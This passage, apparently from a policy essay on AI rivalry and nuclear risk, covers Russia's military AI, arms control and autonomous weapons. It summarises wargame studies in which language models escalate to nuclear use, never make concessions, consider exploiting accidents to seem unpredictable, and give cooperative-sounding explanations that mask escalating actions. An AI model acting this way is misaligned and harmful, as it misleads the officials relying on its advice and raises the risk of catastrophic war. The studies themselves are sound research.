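Suppose a state would suffer 100 points of damage if its rival attacked first. If both sides' weapons can survive an attack, striking first doesn't reduce that damage, so even frightened leaders have no reason to do it. If the leaders believed that striking first would cut the damage to 60 points, they would do better to strike if they thought the chance of an attack was more than 60 per cent. If they expected to cut it to 20 points, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent. The rival can make the same calculation, and has more to fear if it thinks the other side's threshold is low.

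Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about this kind of mutual fear during a crisis or early in a war. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, warns that a state could feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

The precautions a state takes when it fears an attack can be dangerous even if no attack comes. It may move its weapons around, keep more of them ready to fire, or plan to launch as soon as radar shows incoming missiles. In January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising from Norway and feared it was an American missile. The alarm reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message hadn't reached the radar crews.

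### Russia's AI industry

Russia's AI industry is much better suited to the war in Ukraine than to a race for frontier models. *Russia's AI industry fuels the war*, an October 2026 study by the Ukrainian think tank Kontur, identified 106 companies and institutions. Of these, 34 develop AI for drones, ground robots and weapon systems, and 12 are universities or research institutes doing military work. Others work on surveillance and censorship, and Russia's security agencies use facial recognition in city cameras to track men of conscription age.

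Russian officials call their approach "sovereign AI". Kontur argues that in practice this means coping with sanctions and adapting Western technology to Russian needs, with little attempt at fundamental research. The practical results include drones that can recognise a target and guide themselves at the end of a flight.

Russia's main obstacle is a shortage of chips. It can't buy the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced ones, and it pays about twice the pre-war price for sanctioned electronics. Front companies still get a lot of these electronics into the country. Kontur estimates that about $4 billion worth of export-controlled chips have reached Russia since 2022. About 90 per cent of Russia's microelectronics imports passed through China in 2023.

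Smuggling works better for drones than for frontier AI. A drone needs a few chips, which a front company can buy in small batches, while a developer training a frontier model needs tens of thousands of the best chips working together. Computer equipment and servers worth more than $416 million reached Russia through India in 2024, according to Kontur. The servers in the Supermicro smuggling case were worth about six times as much, though India is only one route into Russia.

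Kontur wants tighter sanctions, so it has a reason to stress both how much the industry contributes to the war and how much it depends on imports. By its count, the sanctions are uneven, with 38 of the 106 organisations under none and only nine sanctioned by all four of the United States, the European Union, Britain and Ukraine.

Russia has also lost skilled people. Its digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, around a tenth of the workforce in IT companies, had left that year and not come back. Most were still working for Russian employers from abroad, and few were AI researchers, so the figure is a poor measure of how much AI talent Russia lost. The break-up of Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, is better evidence of that loss. Its Dutch parent sold the Russian business in 2024, kept a large group of engineers outside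 the country and became Nebius, which rents AI computing power to Western companies, including Microsoft.

### Putin's speech of November 2026

At a Moscow AI conference on 26 November 2026, Putin described Russia's dependence on foreign technology as a security threat. He said Russia must not end up in a situation where foreigners "press a button and everything stops working", as reported in Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* ("Putin: We Can't Allow AI to Be Used Against Russia", 2026). He thought it just as dangerous for them to secretly use the software for their own purposes. He recalled that foreign partners had left and put Russian businesses in a difficult position.

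Putin's answer was to keep betting on "sovereign" foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products, according to RT's *Путин: Россия продолжит делать ставку на развитие суверенных моделей ИИ* ("Putin: Russia Will Keep Betting on Sovereign AI Models", 2026). He wanted institutions to digitise more material so that models could learn Russian values, and he wanted companies and the state to build data centres together quickly. Izvestia's *Путин выступил на конференции* ("Putin Speaks at a Conference", 2026) reported that he also proposed updating the national AI strategy to run to 2036.

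Putin also revised his line about the ruler of the world. RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* ("Putin Revises His Words About the 'Ruler of the World' in AI", 2026) reported him saying that even the newest models don't guarantee superiority, and that people and autonomous systems have to work together. This is close to Jeffrey Ding's view that using a technology well matters more than inventing it. The view is also convenient for a president whose country has no frontier developer, but if he believes it, he has less reason to attack another country over its lead in models.

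Neither Putin's plans nor Kontur's findings suggest that Russia will reach the frontier soon. Public-private partnerships can put up buildings, but they don't solve the chip shortage. Some "sovereign" models are also built on foreign ones. T-Bank, a large Russian bank, made T-Pro by further training Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download.

### How Russia could compensate

Russia's best-tested way of protecting itself is to make its weapons harder to destroy. It already has missiles on trucks and submarines, and Poseidon shows that Russia will pay for an exotic weapon to get around a defence that doesn't yet work. Its bombers are more exposed, and attacking them doesn't require superintelligence. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and hit strategic bombers on their airfields. Spreading forces out is slow and expensive, but it gives leaders more time to think in a crisis,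 so other countries should mostly welcome it.

Raising alert levels is faster and riskier. In February 2022, Putin publicly ordered Russia's deterrent forces onto a "special regime of combat duty", but American officials then reported no significant change in what those forces did. That suggests he was sending a signal more than preparing to fire. Russia's written doctrine is more worrying than that order in a world of AI-assisted hacking. Since 2020 it has allowed a nuclear response to an attack on state or military sites that would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. This wording could cover a cyberattack, or cyber-espionage that Russian officers mistake for one.

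The Soviet Union set a precedent for automating part of nuclear retaliation when it put a system called Perimeter into service in 1985. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If it then lost contact with the high command and its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, the authority to fire would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. If the crew went ahead, rockets would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers had also considered a version with no crew, but Soviet leaders rejected it.

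Perimeter could make a crisis safer, because leaders who know that someone will retaliate for them have less need to fire on an uncertain warning. But the Soviet Union kept it secret, so it did nothing to discourage an American attack. A Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still in service. In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev reminded Trump of the "Dead Hand", Perimeter's nickname, during an online quarrel, and Trump ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response. No public evidence shows that Russia has added modern AI to Perimeter or taken people out of it. A government that feared losing its leaders and communications in the first minutes of a war would be more tempted to do either.

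Russia could probably sabotage a data centre or its power supply, though it might not be able to contain the effects. American and British officials blame Russian military intelligence for NotPetya, a destructive computer program that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and crippled companies around the world, including some in Russia. Western officials also blame Russia for parcels that caught fire in German and British delivery depots in 2024. Russia denies involvement. These attacks weren't aimed at AI projects, and they don't show that Russia could hold back American AI for long.

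Russia already relies heavily on China for components, and the two governments want to cooperate more. The joint declaration that Xi and Putin issued in May 2026 covered subjects ranging from AI to protecting rare tigers, according to Gulf Today (2026), so its mention of AI is weak evidence of serious cooperation in that field. China has had few advanced chips to spare since the American controls of November 2026. It can easily let Russia use its open models, but it would have little reason to share its best systems with a neighbour that might one day be a rival. Relying on China would also leave Russia with another version of Putin's problem, because Beijing could press the button instead of Washington.

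### What remains of nuclear arms control

No treaty has limited the American and Russian arsenals since New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on long-range weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. It also limited each to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. FAS's *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024.

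Putin had offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, then told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, which is a political promise without inspections. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, pointed out the same month that the United States could deploy nuclear weapons from its reserve if the president ordered it.

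The loss of the treaty matters more if AI makes weapons easier to find. Suppose a state has 200 warheads and expects 20 to survive an attack that destroys 90 per cent. If a rival's better sensors let an attack destroy 95 per cent, the state needs 400 warheads for 20 to survive. Its easiest response to a small improvement in a rival's AI may therefore be to double its arsenal, which no treaty now forbids.

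Lewis gives these figures for the three arsenals:

| State | Warheads | Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,748 (2023) | 659 (2022) |
| Russia | About 4,600 | 540 (2022) |
| China | More than 600 | About 492 (2025) |

The countries are much closer in their numbers of missiles and bombers than in their numbers of warheads, so Lewis proposes that each promise to have no more than 700 missiles and bombers. No country would have to give any up, and they could do most of the checking by satellite. Russia could also add another 160, which would let it spread its warheads out more. However, the promise wouldn't limit warheads, and China's empty silos would be awkward to count.

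### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump, Xi and Putin held an unprecedented three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated the 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set out no steps to limit their arsenals, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported.

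Reuters reporters Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, judged that Trump's trip had produced few tangible results. The rest of the declaration dealt with United Nations reform, fuel supplies and officials' immunity from international courts. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, noted that the declaration named no current war. It didn't address AI either. The agreement on human involvement in military AI that Bessent described was between Trump and Xi, so it doesn't bind Russia, which inherited Perimeter.

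Daryl Kimball called the nuclear part "useful but woefully insufficient" in Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The United States, Russia and China have had a formal nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament. The United States still had no arms negotiations with Russia or China. In one small sign of movement, Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the two larger powers make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The omission is weak evidence of a new policy, especially as China had refused to join talks in February.

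### What a third power changes

Most arguments about an AI race imagine two players. Adding Russia makes some dangers smaller and others larger.

Open war between the United States and China becomes less attractive because Russia would gain from it. In the earlier example, a declining state attacked if it would lose less than 1.5 points from war. If war with the United States would do China 1.2 points of damage, China would attack. But if China also counts Russia's gain in relative strength as a loss of 0.5 points, its total loss would be 1.7 points, and it would wait.

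A third power makes covert attacks harder to deter. If the United States and China were the only powers, American officials would have an obvious suspect when a data centre burned down. With Russia as a third, either Russia or China could attack and hope that Washington blamed the other. The deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed would have to work between each pair of states, including pairs that aren't close competitors in AI.

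Steps the United States takes against one rival can also frighten another. American sensors that could track Chinese submarines might track Russian ones too. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it said it needed defences against smaller hostile states and terrorists, but Russia began working on ways to get past those defences.

Equality is also harder to define among three states than between two, because three can't each match the other two combined. If each has 1,000 warheads and the United States wants to match both rivals, it needs 2,000. Russia then needs 3,000 to do the same, and the United States in turn needs 4,000. They can avoid this race if each is content with enough weapons to retaliate after an attack, which is all Fearon thinks deterrence requires.

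Restraint also takes more trust when a state has two rivals instead of one. With Katzke and Futerman's scores, a state facing one rival should hold back from racing to superintelligence if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the rival will too. If two rivals both have to hold back, and they decide independently and are equally likely to do so, the state needs to see more than a one-in-three chance for each. Russia can't race at the frontier today, so for now this matters less than its ability to sabotage an agreement it dislikes.

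Russia's position is also the closest thing to a test of what a clear AI lead does. The American lead over Russia has been large for years and is hard for Moscow to deny. Russia hasn't attacked to end that lead or yielded because of it. It has continued its war in Ukraine despite American pressure, and Trump still treated Putin as one of three leaders responsible for world peace. The test is limited because today's AI can't threaten Russia's nuclear arsenal. But it suggests that an AI lead gives a state little power over a nuclear rival that trusts its own deterrent, and that China, with a smaller but growing arsenal and much better AI than Russia, would be at least as hard to coerce.

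## Autonomous weapons, machine speed and escalation

Military AI could make wars more likely, or harder to stop, long before anyone builds superintelligence. It already includes drones that can steer themselves into a target, such as some of Russia's. Some of the dangers are greatest between close rivals, and others grow when one state is far ahead.

### How military AI could make a conflict grow

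Speed is the most familiar worry. If a rival's systems can find and attack targets within minutes, a government has less time to check whether a warning is false, and it may hand more decisions to machines to keep up. This pressure is strongest between close rivals. A state that is far ahead can safely take longer to check a warning, but its weaker opponent still has to decide quickly.

Fast systems on two sides could also react to each other in ways that nobody tested. Suppose two countries set their drone fleets to answer any attack with 20 per cent more force than they received. Neither setting looks reckless, but after ten responses the attacks are about six times as large as the first one. Governments would have more than a week to step in if each response took a day, but less than a minute if each took a few seconds.

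CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists such "flash wars" among the risks analysts fear. The name recalls the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices down by about 9 per cent and most of the way back up within an hour. Stock exchanges can suspend trading, but two enemies have no shared mechanism for halting their forces. A flash war needs fast automated forces on both sides, so the danger is mainly between states with similar levels of military automation, regardless of which has the better frontier models.

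Software errors are dangerous because every copy of a program has the same flaw. Suppose 100 human operators each have an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day. On average there will be one wrong attack a day, and more than five on fewer than one day in 1,000. Now suppose 100 drones run the same program, and there is a 1 per cent chance each day that the enemy finds a decoy that fools it. The average is still one wrong attack a day, but on one day in 100, all 100 drones attack the wrong target. A rival might accept that one stray attack was an accident, but would be much less likely to believe that 100 were.

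How often this happens depends mostly on how carefully the state involved tests its weapons, so it matters which state that is. The closeness of the race matters too, because the pressure to rush out unreliable systems that Imbrie and Kania describe is greatest when the race is tight. Testing also can't prevent every kind of unwanted escalation, because a weapon that works perfectly can still frighten a rival into war. NDU Press (2023) distinguishes accidents from deliberate acts that a rival finds more threatening than intended.

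Officers may also trust a machine's advice too much, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The risk probably depends more on training and military culture than on the balance of power.

Using force becomes politically easier as a state's lead grows, which brings war closer to the "riskless warfare" that Pruet and colleagues' experts feared. A clear lead could therefore make smaller wars more tempting, even if it reduced the pressure for speed in a confrontation between great powers.

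### Speed in a wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, drew on a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also sent messages by changing how much freedom their machines had. Giving a machine more freedom can show resolve because it makes backing down harder, but for the same reason it makes a mistake harder to stop.

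Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those showing that a rival wants to de-escalate. A commander might notice that enemy ships have slowed and decide to wait, while a system that only tracks whether the ships are within range could miss the signal.

The RAND team called its work exploratory and recommended trying more scenarios. A single wargame can show that machine speed might cause escalation, but not how often it would do so in a real crisis.

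### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. These experiments reveal little about drones, but they matter because armed forces are starting to use such models to analyse crises and suggest responses.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now obsolete. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack.

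All five models escalated at the start, and all tended to build up their armed forces. In some runs, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn. Nuclear attacks were rare. In the peaceful scenario, they made up 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2's. The exception was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. It chose nuclear attack about 7 per cent of the time. Rivera and colleagues called the study a proof of concept and accepted that different instructions could have made the models more or less aggressive.

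Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, then repeated the peaceful scenario with a small model from the French company Mistral. Making its answers less random cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They concluded that calls to restrict such models were premature. But they tested only one model, and a commander who wanted aggressive advice could presumably get it just as easily by changing the instructions to favour escalation.

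Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more demanding game. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did. Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself.

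| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or beyond | Reached strategic nuclear threats or beyond | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Payne's scale places a threat of strategic attack above the use of tactical weapons, so the first column may include some games in which a model only made threats. Even so, the models readily took nuclear steps, and they never used any of their eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a token gesture to complete surrender. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

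Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, but in only one of six without. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Still, the result fits the fear that a leader who is running out of time will take risks that would otherwise seem irrational.

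The simulation also included accidents, in which the program replaced a model's move with a more extreme one and told only that model. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen an extreme nuclear step and an accident escalated it further. In this game, accidents were most dangerous when the players had already escalated close to all-out war. Some models considered exploiting their own accidents to look unpredictable.

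No humans played Payne's game, so it can't show that models are more aggressive than people. Every game also ended with a winner, which may have discouraged concessions.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test and found less escalation. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the countries and wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The share of answers that threatened nuclear use ranged from 8 to 22 per cent across the models.

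Part of the difference comes from counting single decisions instead of whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an 8 per cent chance of making a nuclear threat each turn would make at least one in about 74 per cent of 16-turn games, so the frequent nuclear threats in Payne's games are not so surprising. But a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would do so in only about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the deadlines and from facing an opponent who hits back.

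Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. On 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once might not know that a second answer could be very different.

The developer's country didn't predict how aggressive a model was. GLM chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often (23 per cent of the time) and ERNIE least often (8 per cent), and both are Chinese models. The country a model was advising mattered more. On average, models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in how the two countries use nuclear threats.

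### Models compared with people

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same simulated crisis to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. In the scenario, an American aircraft carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Later, a new AI weapon misfires and kills some of the Chinese crew.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were less like the experts. The models chose to hold fire until fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often chose to let the AI weapon pick targets. The models imitated people poorly. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices, and the debates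 it generated between them had what the researchers called a "farcical harmony".

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four simulations, including one about Taiwan. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

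The students are a weak standard, since a single group made each country's choices and another group might have chosen differently. All six models chose harsher actions in the second round, as the students generally did. The models' explanations were still full of references to cooperation and stability, so an official who read only the explanations could miss the escalation.

These comparisons show that a model can resemble an expert on one decision and differ sharply on the next, but they don't show that models are always more warlike than people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody can yet verify that an advanced model won't cause catastrophic escalation in military use.

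### Whether officers trust machines too much

A human who approves every attack is a safeguard only if that person can spot a bad recommendation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries.

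In the easier trials, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the public. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the cadets' better performance on the task. Rejecting correct advice was far more common, and both groups did so in about 45 per cent of trials.

Distrust of automated systems can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification.

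The cadets' results are encouraging, but they come from an exercise done for course credit rather than from combat. The advice in the experiment was also wrong about as often as it was right. Earlier research found that people make more of these mistakes when a machine is consistently accurate, because they stop checking it. A targeting system that had been right 999 times might therefore be harder to supervise than the one in the experiment.

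In the Taiwan Strait game, Lamparth and colleagues told some expert teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it wasn't, and varied how well its crew knew how to use it. Neither difference had a significant effect on what the experts recommended, which is another reason for concern.

### When a drone is shot down

Drones may also make some crises safer. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

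In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether decision-makers respond differently to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. He gave teams of American national security professionals the same crisis, but told some that a rival had shot down a drone and others that it had shot down a crewed aircraft. According to Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, every team that lost a crewed aircraft proposed retaliatory strikes, while none of the teams that lost a drone did. Lin-Greenberg's survey experiment with military officers supported the results.

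He argues that losing a drone provokes less anger and gives a government less reason to weaken the attacker's forces. Money seems to matter much less than lives. When Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been in it.

This is some of the best evidence that military technology can calm a crisis, but it has limits. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) raised the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way. The games also covered attacks on drones, not attacks by them. If a drone kills 20 soldiers, their government must answer for their deaths, whether or not the drone had a pilot.

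Lin-Greenberg also expects governments to use force more often when they can send drones. Suppose crewed patrols lead to two shootdowns in a decade, each with a 10 per cent chance of starting a larger conflict. If drones cut that chance to 2 per cent, they would make a larger conflict less likely overall only if there were fewer than about ten shootdowns in the same period. Nobody knows the real figures, but a fivefold increase in shootdowns is plausible when no pilot's life is at stake.

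A drone may also be a weaker warning to a rival, because the country sending it has less to lose. Some players in Lin-Greenberg's games preferred a crewed bomber because it showed that the United States had "skin in the game", and the RAND study also found that crewed systems may deter better.

### Whether better information prevents mistakes

Drones and AI could prevent some crises by giving governments a more accurate picture of what is happening. Lin-Greenberg describes a theory called "deterrence by detection", in which drones discourage surprise attacks by spotting preparations early enough for the other side to get ready. Drones could also show that an alarming troop movement was only an exercise. Rendall and colleagues write that AI might be less prone than leaders to the emotions and mental shortcuts that lead to misjudgement.

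Better information is most useful for reducing risk when both sides can see clearly and believe what they see. Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders in a crisis might instead face a flood of AI-generated data and deliberate deception, with little time to tell one from the other. Good surveillance can also help an attacker, since a drone that locates missile launchers also helps to target them. Better information therefore seems most likely to reduce risk when governments have time to examine it, and faster weapons leave them less time.

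### What armed forces were using in 2026

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most weapons that people call AI weapons don't fit this definition because a person still chooses the target. The person also flies a remote-controlled drone, but a drone with automated guidance steers itself to the target.

Some autonomous weapons are decades old. Israel's Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. American Patriot missile batteries can fire automatically at incoming threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Modern AI makes it possible to build weapons that choose among vehicles and people by sight, which is much harder than recognising a radar signal.

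Both armies in Ukraine have a strong reason to automate their drones, because jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot and a drone that can finish its attack without that link is much harder to stop. Kontur found target recognition or automated guidance in several Russian drones, including the Lancet, the Geran-4 and the V2U, but found no fully autonomous ones. Russian companies were also working on swarms, but Kontur found no sign of practical use.

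Ukrainian military intelligence had made a stronger claim in 2025, saying that the V2U could search for and choose targets by itself. Both claims come from a country at war with Russia, so Kontur has more reason to exaggerate Russia's AI than to play it down. This makes its more modest finding easier to believe.

Ukraine uses software such as Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield reports and recommend actions, according to Kahn and colleagues. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said its drones had carried out some attacks without a human operator. Companies have an interest in making such claims, and outsiders can rarely check them, because a video of a drone hitting a tank looks much the same whether a person or a program chose the tank.

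The clearest American example is Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system in the war against Iran. It advises people, and reportedly gave commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. People still made the decisions, but perhaps without much thought. If ten officers had split the 1,000 targets of the war's first 24 hours and worked without a break, they would have had about 14 minutes to check each one. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

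The public evidence is weakest for China, which hasn't fought a major war since 1979. It displayed uncrewed aircraft and large underwater drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but that can't show how much their software decides. Kahn and colleagues report that China, like the United States and Russia, is experimenting with AI advice in its command structure. Trump and Xi's agreement on human involvement in military AI doesn't settle how much a person has to check before approving an attack.

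### Whether a clear leader would wait

People who favour a clear leader can argue that a state with a comfortable lead has time to test its weapons and keep people in charge of them. American policy gives this argument some support. The Pentagon issued its first rules on autonomous weapons in 2012, when the United States was well ahead in military drones and no close rival was forcing it to hurry.

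Later events fit the argument less well. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The United States was ahead of China in AI but worried about China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. A state that leads in AI still faces pressure to automate if it is behind in something else, and its lead may even encourage it to use AI to make up the difference.

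The war against Iran is even harder to reconcile with the claim. Iran was far behind the United States in AI, yet American forces used AI to choose targets faster than ever. They did so because it worked and because Iran could do little to punish them for it, not because they were trying to keep up with an Iranian system.

Russia and Ukraine are far from the frontier of AI but have moved quickly to put it into weapons. Jamming and heavy losses gave them reasons to do so regardless of who had the best language model. Rendall and colleagues suggest that states losing ground may be the most tempted to automate, even in decisions about nuclear weapons. A clear American lead might therefore give Moscow or Beijing a reason to automate faster, even if it allowed Washington to slow down.

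These are only a few cases, and the countries differ in many ways besides their position in AI. So far, though, whether a country is at war seems to be a better predictor of how fast it automates its weapons than whether it is ahead or behind in AI. A clear leader would have more freedom to deploy autonomous weapons slowly against a great power, but it would have little reason to be slow against a country that couldn't fight back.

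## Whether a lead makes safety measures and agreements easier

People who want a clear AI leader expect it to use its advantage to be careful, and expect its rivals to then agree to rules. The leader has a selfish reason for caution because a badly built superintelligence would endanger the country that built it, whereas a strong country risks little by being careless with weapons aimed at a weak enemy.

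### A model in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.2 has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

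Each team in the model values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. If enmity is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if enmity is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, capped at 1.

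Suppose enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by cutting its own to just under 0.3. It would then have nearly a 30 per cent chance of success, which it prefers to letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to cut its safety too. Once the leader is down to 0.2, the second team could overtake it only by giving up safety altogether, which would guarantee a disaster. The second team therefore stops competing, and the leader doesn't need to go below 0.2.

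If enmity is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 20 per cent chance of a safe outcome, and a lead of 0.8 gives an 80 per cent chance. If enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a 40 per cent chance.

This supports the claim that a bigger lead makes for a safer leader, but reducing enmity works just as well. Suppose a country with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 restricts its rival's chip supply and increases its lead to 0.3. Its chance of a safe outcome rises from 40 to 60 per cent if enmity stays the same. If the rival's resentment and the country's own suspicion raise enmity to 0.75, the chance remains 40 per cent.

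### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other, and usually when more teams take part. The table applies their formulas to a race where enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2, so differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as cutting safety.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
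|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks, but these teams seldom win. When teams also know their rivals' capabilities, even a very strong team takes risks if another is close behind.

There are exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know one another's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then more likely to be highly capable.

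The result on information complicates the case for a clear leader, because a lead is clear only if the teams know about it. The two-team race in the table is perfectly safe when the teams have no information. When they know the size of the lead, the race is equally safe only if the lead is at least 1, which happens by chance only a quarter of the time. Openness about AI could therefore make a reckless race more likely, even while making war by miscalculation less likely.

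### Who the teams are

The model's teams could be countries or companies. If they are companies, the American lead over China may not be the one that matters. Suppose an American company is 0.6 ahead of its best Chinese rival, with enmity of 1, and 0.05 ahead of another American company, with enmity of only 0.25. The Chinese rival alone would let it choose a safety level of 0.6. The American one forces it down to 0.2, even though the two companies get on much better. (The original model has the same enmity between all teams, so this is a small extension of it.)

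Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which is what Aschenbrenner wanted the American labs to do. In the example, a merger would triple the chance of a safe outcome.

The model also assumes that every team knows how dangerous each shortcut is and cares about the danger, though Trump, for example, dismisses such dangers. It leaves out preventive war because the teams can't attack each other.

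### Whether leaders have been cautious

The Manhattan Project is a good test of whether a leader will slow down, because its scientists began by racing Germany. In late 1944, American intelligence found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project didn't slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because the original reason for the work had gone, but almost nobody followed him. The United States was still fighting Japan, so it had another reason to hurry.

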